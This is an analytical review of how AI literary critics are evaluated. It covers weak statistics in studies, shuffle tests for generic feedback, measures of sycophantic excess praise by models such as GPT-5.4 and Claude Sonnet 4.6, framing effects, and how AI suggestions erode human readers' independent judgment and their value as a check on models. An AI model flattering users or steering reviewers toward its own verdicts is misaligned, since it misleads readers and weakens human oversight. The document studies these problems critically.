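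The evidence that the training worked is thin. Zou and Xu trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and tested it on 20 pairs of story choices, each with a better and a worse option. They used the probabilities it assigned to the options, rather than asking it for a verdict, to calculate how much more strongly the story's context favoured the better option. The average gap grew from 14.4 to 23.9, while the gap for 20 factual pairs did not change significantly.

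The p-value for the improvement was 0.041, meaning that a gain at least this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time if training had no effect. But Zou and Xu tested the model at seven points during training and selected the point with the strongest result on those same 20 pairs. If the seven tests were independent, at least one would produce a result this strong by chance about 25% of the time. They were not independent, because they came from a single training run, so the real figure is between 4% and 25%. Testing the selected model on a new set of pairs would show whether the improvement holds.

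Another of Zou and Xu's measurements worsened after training. The model assigned lower probability to 20 passages from published literary works, and the drop was slightly larger than for factual texts. They attribute the drop to a general narrowing of the model's predictions, which can happen even as the model gets better at choosing between options. That explanation is possible, but they never had the trained model judge new stories alongside experts, so its agreement with expert verdicts is unknown.

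### SAGE and the question of who agreed

Wang and Zhou (2026), in *SAGE*, report much more impressive figures of over 94% "inter-rater agreement" and 98.8% "convergence" in judging the cultural, emotional and philosophical depth of 100 short stories. Fifty of the stories are by canonical authors such as Chekhov and Woolf, 30 come from old pulp magazines, and 20 are by language models.

GPT-5-mini did all the rating. It scored each story from 1 to 5 on four aspects of each kind of depth, then reviewed its own work in four further rounds. A score counted as converged if it moved by less than 0.3 between the fourth and fifth rounds. But the model could change only its confidence in the fourth round and was told to consolidate in the fifth, so there was little reason for the scores to move.

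The other rater was GPT-5-mini again, acting as a validator. According to the main text, it worked without access to the first rater's output, but according to the appendix, it received all five rounds. If the appendix is right, the validator had access to the scores it was supposed to check independently.

The definition of agreement is also loose, because two scores agree if they differ by less than half a point, and the scores in each group of stories were close together. For emotional depth, the pulp stories averaged 4.04 with a standard deviation of 0.24. If those scores follow a bell curve, a validator that gave every pulp story 4.04 without reading it would be within half a point about 96% of the time. For the canonical stories, whose scores varied somewhat more, the figure would be 89%. Scores for the separate aspects probably varied more than these overall scores, and so did scores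 for philosophical depth, so giving every story the average score would produce less agreement there.

Wang and Zhou also had the model rate each story from its title and author alone. The average score was 3.72, almost the same as the 3.74 it gave with the full text. Wang and Zhou suggest that textual analysis and critical reputation may lead to the same assessment. But individual stories may have received different scores under the two conditions, and the model may have recognised famous stories from their text. The 20 AI-written stories had no critical reputation to recall, so it is unclear what the model based their title-only scores on. For someone judging an unpublished novel, these results don't show that the critic's score depends on the book's content.

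The model ranked the groups as a literary scholar might, with the canon at 4.02, pulp at 3.85 and AI stories at 2.83. As with the averages for writing systems, ranking groups correctly is weak evidence that the model can judge single stories. Wang and Zhou acknowledge that the 94% figure reflects agreement between two AI evaluators and that professional critics still need to validate the method. They nevertheless conclude that its reliability is comparable to that of expert literary criticism, although they did not compare the two.

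### A fair comparison on novels

None of these studies compared a critic with experts who had read a whole novel. Such a test would need at least four experts, so that each can be compared with the majority of three others. Before seeing any critique, each expert would score and rank the books and write down the most serious faults, with passages and reasons. The critic would do the same. For each expert in turn, researchers could then compare how closely the expert and the critic each agree with the majority of the other three.

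The critic's agreement with an editor about faults should also be compared with the agreement between two editors. A critic that names three of the eight main faults an editor listed may be doing better than a second editor, who might name only two. Someone who doesn't know which list came from the critic should decide whether two remarks describe the same fault, and record separately whether they give the same reason.

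The books should include human novels, ordinary AI-written ones and some from models fine-tuned on good fiction, because a critic that matches experts on one kind may fail on another. It also helps to report how often trivial rules, such as always choosing the longer book or the human one, agree with the experts, because a critic that barely beats those rules has shown little literary judgment.

The main obstacle is reading time. Fifteen novels of 90,000 words would take each expert about 87 hours to read, or nearly 350 hours for four experts. Fifteen books make 105 possible pairs, but each book appears in fourteen of them, so the pairs provide less information than 105 independent comparisons. Even with independent comparisons, a 74% agreement rate would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points. A test of this size could identify a critic that chooses almost at random, but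 it could not reliably distinguish a critic with 74% agreement from one with 70%.

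## Testing for generic, flattering and homogenizing feedback

Comparing a critic with experts on whole novels takes hundreds of hours of reading. Quicker tests can catch three common faults in critiques. Feedback is generic if it would suit almost any book, flattering if it praises a book more than the book deserves, and homogenizing if it makes books more alike. A critique can have one of these faults without the others. For example, a remark about a burned letter in a mystery novel can be specific to that book and still overpraise its twist.

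### Generic feedback and the shuffle test

"The middle could be tighter" is a safe remark about almost any novel. A critic that worked from a thin summary, or failed to connect distant chapters, can fill a critique with remarks like this. Checking each remark separately doesn't expose the problem, because many are true.

The shuffle test pairs a critique with the wrong text. A critique that fits the wrong text nearly as well contains little that is specific to the right one. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?*, ran this test on scientific feedback. They had GPT-4 comment on thousands of papers and measured the share of its comments that an individual human reviewer had also made. For papers in *Nature* journals the overlap was 30.85%, about the same as between two human reviewers (28.58%). When they swapped GPT-4's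 feedback between papers from the same journal and subject category, the overlap fell to 0.43%. For papers from the machine-learning conference ICLR, it fell from 39.23% to 3.91%.

The test has to swap feedback between similar papers, because feedback on a physics paper won't suit one on cell biology. Even then, a critic can pass by adding details to stock advice. GPT-4 asked for experiments on more datasets about twice as often as human reviewers did, and commented on novelty less than a tenth as often. If it named different datasets each time, the same habitual request could repeatedly pass as specific feedback.

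A version for fiction should therefore remove the identifying details first:

1. The critic writes ten remarks on each of five unpublished mysteries of similar length.
2. An assistant replaces names, quotations and other giveaways with neutral descriptions. "The burned letter needs more preparation" becomes "the final twist needs more preparation".
3. Someone who has read the first book receives the ten remarks about it, mixed with the ten about the second book, and marks which ones fit. The reader of the second book does the same with remarks about the third, and so on around the list.

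A specific remark survives the second step. "A character loses a hand and later uses both" still fits only the novel about Tom.

Suppose 40 of the first critic's 50 remarks fit the right book and 15 fit the wrong one, a gap of 50 percentage points (80% − 30%). Of the second critic's 50 remarks, 45 fit the right book and 38 fit the wrong one, a gap of only 14 points. Anyone who checked only accuracy would choose the second critic, although most of its remarks also fit another mystery. With one reader per book, the test takes about 29 hours of reading.

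A remark that fits the wrong book can still be a good one. If most of the five mysteries have slow middles, an accurate critic will make that remark about several of them. Running human editors' remarks through the same test shows how much overlap is normal.

Another useful test is to ask the critic for a critique based only on the title and the blurb. Ghiasvand and colleagues did the equivalent with photographs that people had posted online for comment. They compared the models' critiques with human ones, using a similarity score that rises when two texts cover the same topics. GPT-5.5 scored 0.651 with the right photograph, 0.579 with only the poster's title and description, and 0.541 with a wrong photograph. Across all the models and prompts tested without a photograph, adding the right one raised the score by only about 0.03.

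The score is coarse and could miss a precise observation about one corner of a picture. Still, most of the resemblance to human critiques came from the poster's own words and the models' habitual way of writing. When the photograph was missing, Kimi-K2.6 declined to critique it for 11% of posts, and the other models rarely or never declined.

A remark about a novel is suspect if it also appears in a critique written from the blurb alone, unless the critic can support it with a passage. The simplest remedy for generic feedback is to ask why each point matters in this particular book.

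### Length that passes for usefulness

A generic critique can look thorough because it covers everything. In Ghiasvand and colleagues' study, people mentioned composition in 48% of their critiques and mood in about 11%, while the models mentioned composition in at least 97% and mood in at least 61%.

Four AI judges then compared each model's critique of a photograph with a human critique of the same photograph and chose the more useful one. The models were limited to 50 to 150 words in one condition and 30 to 60 in the other, which is close to the human average of 54. The table shows how often the judges preferred the model's critique, averaged over all four.

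| Model | 50–150 words | 30–60 words |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 33.5% | 28.7% |
| InternVL3-8B | 35.0% | 27.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 74.5% | 57.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 80.2% | 60.8% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 92.2% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.2% | 86.2% |

On average, the judges liked every model's critiques less when they were shorter, though two judges slightly preferred the weakest model's short critiques to its long ones. Some of the drop may reflect a real loss of quality, because a shorter critique has room for fewer useful points. The judges were also models, and people might react differently. The strongest models still won most comparisons when their critiques were as long as human ones, so length explained only part of their advantage.

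Someone comparing critics of novels should give them all the same word limit and the same maximum number of remarks. To find out whether length alone impresses readers, a tester can pad a copy of one critique with restatements. If readers rate the padded copy as more useful than the original, they are mistaking length for usefulness.

### How approval rewards praise

Training on people's ratings can encourage flattery, because people tend to enjoy compliments. Suppose two critiques make the same points, but one adds praise, and raters prefer that one 60% of the time. A reward model trained on these ratings will score the critique with praise ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, points higher. Reinforcement learning then makes praise more likely, for weak books as well as strong ones, unless raters penalise unearned praise in other comparisons.

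Praise has legitimate uses. In *From Crafting Text to Crafting Thought* (Liu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), five of the ten university writing tutors who described how they work used compliments and encouraging language to affirm students' abilities. Such praise can help someone finish a draft, but it misleads a reader who has to decide which of two novels is better.

To measure flattery, a tester has to separate excess praise from the praise a text deserves. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, define it as

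excess praise = max(0, observed praise − warranted praise).

A model finds each sentence that praises the user and scores its intensity from 0 to 1. The sum of these scores is the observed praise. Suppose a reply contains three compliments scored 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, for a total of 2.0. If the user's contribution warranted 0.8, the excess praise is 1.2. The full method does this separately for praise of the person, the effort and the result, then combines the three with different weights.

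The warranted amount depends on how good the contribution is and how good one would expect it to be from that person:

warranted praise = α / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁ × (quality − expected ability))).

A five-year-old who solves a simple sum deserves more praise than an engineer who does. Vennemeyer and colleagues set the constants in their measure of excessive praise by judging for themselves whether replies from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised too much. On replies held back for testing, the finished measure scored an excessive reply above an acceptable one 92% of the time, compared with 70% for GPT-5.4 when asked to judge the same replies directly.

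Flattery was rare where answers were plainly right or wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overpraised 0.3% of chemistry answers but 41.9% of answers to moral questions. GPT-5.4 overpraised 53.9% of the moral answers. None of the tests used fiction, but judging a novel is more like moral reasoning than chemistry, because there is rarely an answer key. In a test made up of meaningless statements that sound profound, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found a "poetic, contemplative quality" in "The universe is the ground of a jumble of balance." A model that praises such sentences could easily mistake vague prose in a novel for depth.

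Adding "What do you think?" to a user's statement made excess praise more common in all four models.

| Model | Statement alone | With "What do you think?" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.1% | 15.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.0% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3 30B | 20.4% | 37.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 29.1% | 35.6% |

The most worrying result for a reader comparing two books is how little GPT-5.4's praise varied with merit. Between the least and most deserving tenths of the contributions, warranted praise rose about 200-fold, from 0.04 to 8.12, while GPT-5.4's actual praise rose only from 0.43 to 1.87. If a critic overpraised every novel by the same amount, a reader could still tell which one it thought better, but a critic that praises a poor novel almost as warmly as an excellent one hides the difference between them.

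This measure needs two changes to work on novels. It should leave out the writer's expected ability, because the reader wants to know how good the book is, not how good it is for a beginner's work. It also needs a new way to establish quality, which is harder because a novel has no known score. One solution is to damage a chapter, for example by deleting a clue or making every character speak alike, and have several readers confirm that the damaged version is worse. A well-calibrated critic should praise that version less. The misplaced praise that Rashkin and colleagues found in StoryFeedback suggests that many critics would fail this test.

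### The framing test

A flattering critic responds to the person asking as well as to the text. In the framing test, the user measures this by submitting one story three times, as their own work, as a stranger's and as a celebrated author's. Each submission needs a new conversation with otherwise identical instructions, and the story should be unpublished so that the model can't recognise it.

Scores vary from run to run, so the tester should repeat each version. Suppose that over ten runs each, the story averages 7.9 out of 10 when labeled as the user's own, 7.0 as a stranger's and 8.2 as a celebrated author's. If the scores within each version have a standard deviation of 0.5, chance would typically move the difference between two averages by only about 0.2. The critic therefore adds roughly 0.9 points for the user and 1.2 for fame. The test can't show that 7.0 is the right score, since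 the critic might also score strangers' work too high.

The closest controlled precedent is *The human-authorship halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025), which varied who was said to have written a passage, but not whether it was the user's own. It took 30 retellings from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which tells one trivial incident in 99 styles, and paired them with versions by GPT-4. The judges, 556 people and 13 AI models, chose the passage that better matched the intended style.

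With correct labels, people chose the AI passage 47.8% of the time. When Haverals and Martin swapped the labels, presenting the AI passage as Queneau's, people chose it 61.5% of the time, an increase of 13.7 percentage points. The AI judges chose it 29.8% of the time with correct labels and 64.1% with swapped labels, an increase of 34.3 points. Without labels, they chose it about half the time.

Queneau's fame doesn't seem to explain the models' shift. The shift was about as large with the labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and with "written by an award-winning AI" and "written by a human". How much a famous name would add is therefore still unknown. But the experiment shows that a critic comparing a human novel with an AI-written one should not know which is which.

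The tester should compare the remarks as well as the scores. Haverals and Martin found that judges could treat the same feature as a strength or a weakness depending on the label. A critic might call the same long sentences "assured" under a famous author's name and "overwritten" under the user's. The obvious remedy is to remove names, cover letters and earlier reviews. If the critic needs some framing, "a stranger's manuscript" is safer than "my novel".

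### When harshness invents faults

Telling the critic to be ruthless can replace flattery with unhelpful criticism. If a novel has four faults that the critic can find, but the instructions require ten, at least six of the remarks will be trivial, repeated or false.

A blog post, *When Evaluating Literary Fiction*, illustrates how strongly a negative hint can affect a verdict. Its author gave Google's Gemini 3 the full text of their own 450,000-word novel, presented as someone else's manuscript, and the model graded it 87 out of 100. When the author added a sentence saying that the publisher had rejected the writer's other work 14 times, the grade fell to 35.

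The test used one novel and one model, apparently with a single run for each prompt, so it doesn't reliably estimate the effect. The post reports that the model defended both grades articulately and found real weaknesses each time. The test shows a harsher verdict but doesn't establish that the model made up faults to justify it.

A tester can check whether harsh instructions produce false criticisms by giving the critic the same chapters with neutral and harsh instructions and verifying every remark. Suppose the neutral critique has ten remarks, eight of them sound, and the harsh one has twenty, ten of them sound. The harsh instructions have then added two sound remarks and eight unsound ones. The chapters should include some that careful editors have already corrected, since a critic that reports as many errors in those as in uncorrected chapters is probably filling a quota. Asking for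 "the most serious faults, if there are any" avoids setting a quota.

### Similar critiques and similar stories

Homogenization can mean that critiques resemble one another or that their advice makes stories resemble one another. A critic might describe ten novels differently but advise every author to open with a dramatic event. Ten authors who are all told to "make the ending less predictable" might still write very different endings.

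There is good evidence that AI critiques resemble one another. Besides the repetition in scientific reviews and photo critiques, their criteria seem to converge. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI-generated reviews from the ICLR 2026 conference. The AI-generated reviews gave less weight to clarity and significance than the human ones, and their scores averaged one point higher. Reviewers who rely on AI may also differ from the rest in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that AI caused the whole difference.

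To keep stories varied, the models in *LLM Review* criticize one another's drafts but revise separately. In the test, three models with different personas wrote science-fiction stories of about 300 words.

The paper measures novelty by how far a story is from the most similar passage in a collection of 1,003 classic science-fiction books. In the main test, which used a small Llama model, a single model working alone scored 0.345 and a group taught by one central critic scored 0.393. A group that kept reading one another's drafts scored 0.435, and the LLM Review system scored 0.441. The last two scores are too close to show a clear benefit from hiding revisions. More importantly, this measure doesn't compare the new stories with one another. If all three writers changed their settings to the same unusual underwater city, their stories could move further from the classics while becoming more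 alike.

An older experiment, *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024), did compare the stories directly. In it, 293 people wrote eight-sentence stories. Some could request one idea from GPT-4, some up to five, and the rest had no AI help. Another 600 people rated the stories. Access to five ideas raised novelty ratings by 8.1% and usefulness ratings by 9.0%. Usefulness included whether the story could become a publishable book. The less creative writers gained most.

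But stories by writers with access to AI ideas were more similar to each other. On a 100-point scale, similarity rose by 0.87 points with one idea and 0.72 with five. These increases are small, but the scores of the stories written without AI spanned only 8.1 points. Each writer could therefore benefit while the collection lost variety. The experiment tested ideas offered before writing, and these may limit a story more than criticism of a finished draft does.

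Abdulhai and colleagues studied something closer to editorial advice, though with essays instead of fiction. They used 86 essays about self-driving cars, written before ChatGPT existed, which students had drafted and then revised after comments from a human expert. They gave the same drafts and comments to three AI models and compared the revisions. The students made small changes that went in different directions, while the models made larger changes that moved the essays in a common direction, even when told to make minimal edits.

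Given the same comments, people revised in varied ways while models produced similar revisions. This suggests that much of the sameness came from letting AI do the rewriting. The result doesn't show that AI advice is harmless, because all the comments came from human experts.

A limited search found no experiment that tested whether AI editorial advice makes stories more alike when the authors do their own revising. Researchers could divide 60 authors into three groups of 20 and give the first group AI critiques of their drafts, the second group critiques from human editors, and the third group none. They could measure the average similarity of the 190 pairs of stories in each group before and after revision. If it rose from 0.40 in every group to 0.48 with AI critiques, 0.43 with human critiques and 0.41 with none, the AI critiques would have raised similarity by 0.05 more than the human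 ones. Readers would still have to look at what changed, because stories can also become more alike when their authors correct the same mistakes.

Until someone runs such an experiment, counting how often the same advice appears in critiques of different novels can give some warning. If nine of ten critiques advise cutting description, the critic may have a general bias against description. This matters even when nobody revises the books, because the same bias would count against any novel that uses description well. It could also narrow a writing model's style if developers repeatedly trained the model on the resulting ratings.

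One possible remedy is for the critic to describe a problem without writing the solution. Writor, the tool that Liu and colleagues built from their interviews with tutors, gives writers feedback and questions but avoids producing text they could copy. Thirty instructors, tutors and AI researchers reviewed it and generally rated its approach to feedback as good as or better than that of ordinary chatbots. Their review concerned teaching, so whether this kind of feedback keeps stories more varied remains untested. For the mystery, such a critic would report that readers may not remember the housekeeper's line by chapter 38, and leave the author to decide what to do.

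## Showing critiques to readers without steering them

A critique can replace a reader's judgment instead of informing it, even when it is accurate, specific and fair in tone. How strongly it steers the reader probably depends on how it is presented, such as whether the reader sees it before or after rating the book and whether it includes a verdict. Nobody seems to have tested these choices on people judging whole novels. The closest evidence comes from studies in which people labelled short quotations, screened funding proposals or answered questions with known answers.

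### How suggestions change subjective answers

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked 410 people to label excerpts from community conversations. The main set had 200 excerpts about health and vaccination in New York, each around 600 characters long. For each excerpt, people decided which of 20 themes applied, such as "basing decisions on data", a judgment on which careful readers can disagree.

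One group labelled the excerpts without AI suggestions. The others saw the themes GPT-4 had picked, either as a line of text, as the same line with a note that the suggestions came from AI, or as highlighted options on the form. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it.

People chose only 40% of GPT-4's themes when working alone, but between 81% and 87% when they could see its suggestions. Highlighting especially increased unanimity. With it, all five people chose the same 38% of GPT-4's themes, compared with 8% when they worked alone.

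People took longer with GPT-4's suggestions, at 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt compared with 54 seconds alone, though some of the increase may come from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. With the suggestions, they also felt more confident and thought they understood the task better, but they did no better or worse on questions that checked basic understanding.

The suggestions also made GPT-4 look better than it was. Schroeder and colleagues scored it with F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against labels from people working alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions, although its answers were the same both times. A developer who tests a critic's verdicts against the judgments of readers who have seen its critiques would overrate the critic in the same way.

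Showing readers the same critique also makes their agreement misleading. Suppose two readers choose between two novels at random, so they agree half the time. Then suppose both see the same critique, and each independently adopts the critic's choice half the time. Both adopt it in 25% of cases and always agree. In the other 75%, at least one still chooses at random, so they agree half the time. Their total agreement rises from 50% to 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5, or 62.5%, even though neither reader has noticed anything new about the books.

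These results don't prove that the labels became worse. The unassisted majority is not ground truth, and people may sometimes have missed a theme that GPT-4 identified. But GPT-4's labels agreed more closely with Llama's (0.62) than either model's did with those of people working alone, so some of what people adopted may have been an interpretation common to the models.

### What written reasons add

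A critique gives reasons as well as suggestions, and a field experiment separated the two at MIT Solve, a platform that funds projects with a social purpose. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), 228 people screened 48 real proposals for Solve's health challenge, making 3,002 decisions. Some screeners had no help, some saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or reject, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

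Screeners who saw GPT-4's recommendations, with or without rationales, were 19% more likely to decide as it recommended, particularly when it recommended rejection. Adding rationales increased compliance further but didn't make decisions any better than bare recommendations did. Screeners were swayed by how persuasive a rationale was and how consistently its points favoured the same verdict.

A "better" decision here means one that matched the judgment of four human experts, according to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a company blog post about the experiment. The experiment didn't track which proposals succeeded, so the gain in quality is hard to interpret. If a screener agrees with the experts on 60% of proposals and the AI agrees with them on 70%, the screener can gain ten percentage points by copying the AI without reading the proposals.

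Accounts of the experiment also differ on how much the AI helped. The 2025 abstract reports that AI recommendations beat unaided screening, with or without reasons. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) and other accounts of a newer version report that only the recommendations without reasons did. In all the accounts, adding reasons to the recommendations brought no further improvement.

*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports that rationales changed the mistakes screeners made. Screeners who saw them rejected more proposals that the experts would have advanced. Lane and colleagues were particularly concerned about unconventional proposals with high potential. An unusual novel could be vulnerable in the same way, because it is easy to write a fluent case against it.

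An earlier paper on the experiment, *The Narrative AI Advantage?* by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, has the most relevant result for fiction. It separates objective criteria, which evaluators can measure or verify, from subjective ones, which rely on personal judgment. People followed the AI 12 percentage points more often on subjective criteria when it gave reasons, but reasons made no significant difference on objective ones. Experts and non-experts responded alike, though "expert" here meant someone who worked for, sponsored or reviewed for MIT Solve.

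Another experiment varied how persuasive the written reasons were. According to its abstract on ScienceToStartup, a website that lists research papers, the reasons made no meaningful difference to accuracy, however persuasive they were, compared with showing the AI's prediction alone. They made people rely more on the AI both when it was right and when it was wrong. Exploratory results suggest that the more persuasive reasons may also have slowed people down and made it harder to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones.

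### Fewer corrections where the AI is wrong

The effect of such reliance on accuracy can be measured using questions with known answers. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions, including factual questions, reasoning problems and tests of whether an AI was being deceptive. Three people answered each question in each condition, and their most common answer was taken as the group's answer.

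Researchers tested two kinds of help. In one, Claude Sonnet offered up to three possible answers with short reasons, in random order and without saying which it favoured. In the other, Gemini split the question into smaller ones and answered the ones it was confident about, leaving people to edit its answers and answer the rest.

| | Unassisted | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested answers: all questions | 62.5% | 61.7% |
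| Suggested answers: questions Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Smaller questions: all questions | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Smaller questions: questions Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed because gains and losses nearly offset each other. Sonnet alone was right on 65.3% of the questions. On those, its help raised human accuracy by 7.3 points, which adds 4.8 points (0.653 × 7.3) to overall accuracy. On the remaining 34.7%, human accuracy fell by 16.1 points, which subtracts 5.6 points, for a net loss of 0.8 points.

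People with help were only slightly less accurate than people without it, but they were much less useful as a check on the model. Without help, people were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of all questions. With help, that share fell to about 7%, as inferred from the figures.

Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational. They ran the conditions as separate studies, and their records don't show that they assigned people at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The two kinds of help also came from different models. Still, accuracy on the questions the model got wrong fell by a similar amount with both kinds of help.

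Offering alternatives did not prevent the problem. When Sonnet's top-ranked answer was wrong but another on its list was right, few of the people who chose a listed answer picked the right one. Only 11% did on a test of AI deception, and 16% did on a test that asked which of two replies someone had preferred, the closest of the eight datasets to a question of taste. People could not see the ranking, so they were not simply picking the answer ranked first. The reasons given for the wrong answer may have been more convincing, or people may have found the same mistake tempting.

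Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiments show that some kinds of help avoid this problem. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least sure, seeing its search results and selected quotations raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's verdict was right. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with this evidence and 61.5% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were 84% to 86% accurate when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong.

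### What carries over to fiction

These effects probably run in the same direction for long fiction. Judging a novel is largely subjective, and in the MIT Solve experiment, reasons had the most influence on judgments of subjective criteria. A reader who is unsure whether an ending works has no fact to look up, so they may rely on a confident explanation instead.

The size of the effect is harder to predict. Someone who has spent six hours with a novel has many impressions of their own to compare with the critique, which should make them harder to steer than someone labelling a short excerpt. But they can't quickly reread 90,000 words as they could an excerpt, so they may defer to a remark about chapter 12 because they remember the chapter poorly.

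These measures apply only partly to long fiction. Shi and colleagues had ground truth, so they could compare human accuracy when the model was right with human accuracy when it was wrong. A researcher could do the same with planted flaws, for instance by checking whether readers reject a false report that Tom uses two hands. For matters of taste, the closest equivalent is the MIT Solve approach of comparing decisions with a panel's. For novels, a panel that has read the whole book could serve as the benchmark, though not as ground truth.

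Warnings are the easiest safeguard to add, but they seem to do little. Schroeder and colleagues found no notable difference in how helpful people rated suggestions with and without a note disclosing that they came from AI, and people adopted them heavily either way. Jain and colleagues told people in several places that the assistant could be misleading, but people still relied on it too much when it gave reasons and a verdict. The choices below have a better chance of working because they change what the reader sees or does.

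### Rating before the critique or after it

A reader who rates the novel before seeing the critique leaves a record of their own opinion. If they first give the mystery 7 and later lower it to 5, the change is visible and they can explain it. If they read the critique first, nobody, including the reader, can know what they would have thought without it.

Some evidence from other tasks supports having readers form their own judgment before they see a critique. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) summarises an experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues in which people working with an AI did worse when they saw its answer and reasons before attempting the problem. Some participants in the 2022 study noticed something similar in their own work. Jain and colleagues also cite research in which asking people for an initial decision reduced overreliance. But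 Shi and colleagues only suggest testing the approach on their kind of task, and none of this work involved fiction.

After nearly six hours of reading a book, a reader needs perhaps five more minutes to write down a score, the book's two greatest strengths and its two most serious faults. The written reasons matter because two readers can both give a 7 to very different books.

Readers may not want to rate a story before seeing the critique. According to Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, people typically abandon consumer systems that demand mental effort, even when the effort improves their decisions. In the research it describes, people already inclined to reason carefully gained the most from being made to think. A developer can require a first rating from paid readers, but an app for casual readers would probably have to make it optional.

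Committing to a rating can also make people stubborn. Someone who has given the mystery a 7 may defend that score even after learning that the solution depends on a letter that was burned earlier. Letting readers record doubts with the first rating, such as "7, unless I missed how the letter survived", allows them to change their minds without feeling inconsistent.

This order also prevents the critique from guiding a first reading. If the critic noticed a pattern in the housekeeper's scenes, the reader learns of it only afterwards and has to go back to look. The extra effort seems reasonable when the rating matters, because knowing about a supposed fault in advance can change how the reader sees every later scene.

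The choice is harder for readers who want the critique to save them from reading the whole book. They can still form an independent opinion of the prose from a sample, though not of the plot. Reading eight of the forty chapters, including the first and last, would take about 70 minutes. They could then rate the style and characters before opening the critique, and treat any verdict they reach on the plot as partly the critic's.

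### Evidence with or without a verdict

Based on Jain and colleagues' results, presenting evidence without a verdict is the best-supported way to help people without steering them. A critique of a novel would present passages and the question they bear on, without a score or words like "weak" or "masterly". For the mystery, it might quote the passages about the fire in chapter 6 and the reading of the letter in chapter 38, along with the housekeeper's line in chapter 22, and follow them with the question of whether the explanation is sufficient.

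The MIT Solve result seems to count against giving reasons, since bare recommendations worked at least as well as recommendations with reasons. *Innovating with Generative AI* concludes that the cleanest design for screening is to withhold them. That could suit a publisher with 1,000 manuscripts who mainly wants decisions that match an expert panel, but not someone who wants to understand a book, because a bare "reject" doesn't draw their attention to anything in it. For a developer who wants the critic's score, using it directly is simpler than showing it to a reader and collecting the reader's judgment.

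In Jain and colleagues' experiments, a verdict alone did not significantly mislead people, but a verdict combined with reasoning did. Reasoning gives people grounds for accepting a verdict, even when they haven't checked those grounds. If they are shown only evidence, they have to do the reasoning themselves.

A confidence score can have the same effect as reasoning. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that showing a model's confidence might reduce the model's influence, but Jain and colleagues found that people relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict and confidence together, even though the scores were fairly accurate. A critic should still admit doubt, but it is safer to name the cause, as in "I could not find an earlier mention of a copy", than to attach "85% confident" to an opinion.

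The main weakness of this approach is that the choice of evidence can imply a verdict. Quoting six clumsy sentences in a row makes the prose look bad even if the critic adds no comment, and leaving out chapter 22 would make the burned letter look like a plot hole. For opinions about style, the critique could therefore include randomly chosen passages alongside the critic's own selections.

Readers also have to do more work, and they may refuse if checking takes too long. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes a reading task in which checking the AI's explanation was as hard as doing the task alone, and people just accepted the AI's answer. People are more likely to engage with an explanation that is simpler than the task. A reader may well spend eight minutes checking the two scenes about Tom's hand, but few will spend over an hour rereading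 chapters 14 to 21 to check a claim that the pace is slow. They are more likely to check a count of events in each chapter.

The best form of help may change with practice. Once Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers had more experience, evidence stopped helping them, and reasoning, verdict and confidence shown together reduced their accuracy. A reader who judges novels every week might do best with very little help, perhaps only a list of possible contradictions.

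### Checkable flaws and opinions in separate lists

The MIT Solve experiment gives a good reason to separate facts from opinions, because written explanations made screeners more likely to follow the AI's recommendations only on subjective criteria. Lane and colleagues also tracked mouse clicks. When the AI recommended rejection on objective grounds, screeners who clicked more on the recommendation were more likely to overrule it, especially if it came with an explanation. They may have checked the claim and found it wrong, but they may also have been looking for support for a decision they had already made.

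Mixing checkable errors with opinions can make the opinions look better founded than they are. Suppose a critique shows that Tom ties a rope with a hand he has lost, then calls the dialogue lifeless. The first remark is easy to confirm, and the reader may trust the second because of it. Lane and colleagues found that people responded to consistent criticism across criteria, which suggests that this danger is real. If the remarks on plot, characters and prose all support the same verdict, the critique becomes persuasive partly because they agree.

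With checkable flaws and opinions in separate lists, readers could confirm or dismiss the flaws first, then rate the book, and read the opinions only afterwards. In *AI in the Driver's Seat?*, a Foster School of Business interview, Léonard Boussioux makes the related argument that leaving objective assessments to AI gives people more capacity for nuanced decisions. For a novel, the AI critic would search for contradictions while the reader considers whether the book is moving.

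A list of proven mistakes can distort a reader's verdict because it looks authoritative even when the mistakes hardly matter. A great novel with eight inconsistent dates could seem worse than a dull one with none. Each entry should therefore state what the flaw affects, as in "The date is wrong by a day, and nothing depends on it."

Some remarks, such as the one about the burned letter, also belong in both lists, so the critic has to split them. If it put opinions in the wrong list, it would give them more authority than they deserve. The MIT Solve team compared types of criteria but not ways of arranging them on a page, so the benefit of separate lists remains untested.

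### One critique or two opposed ones

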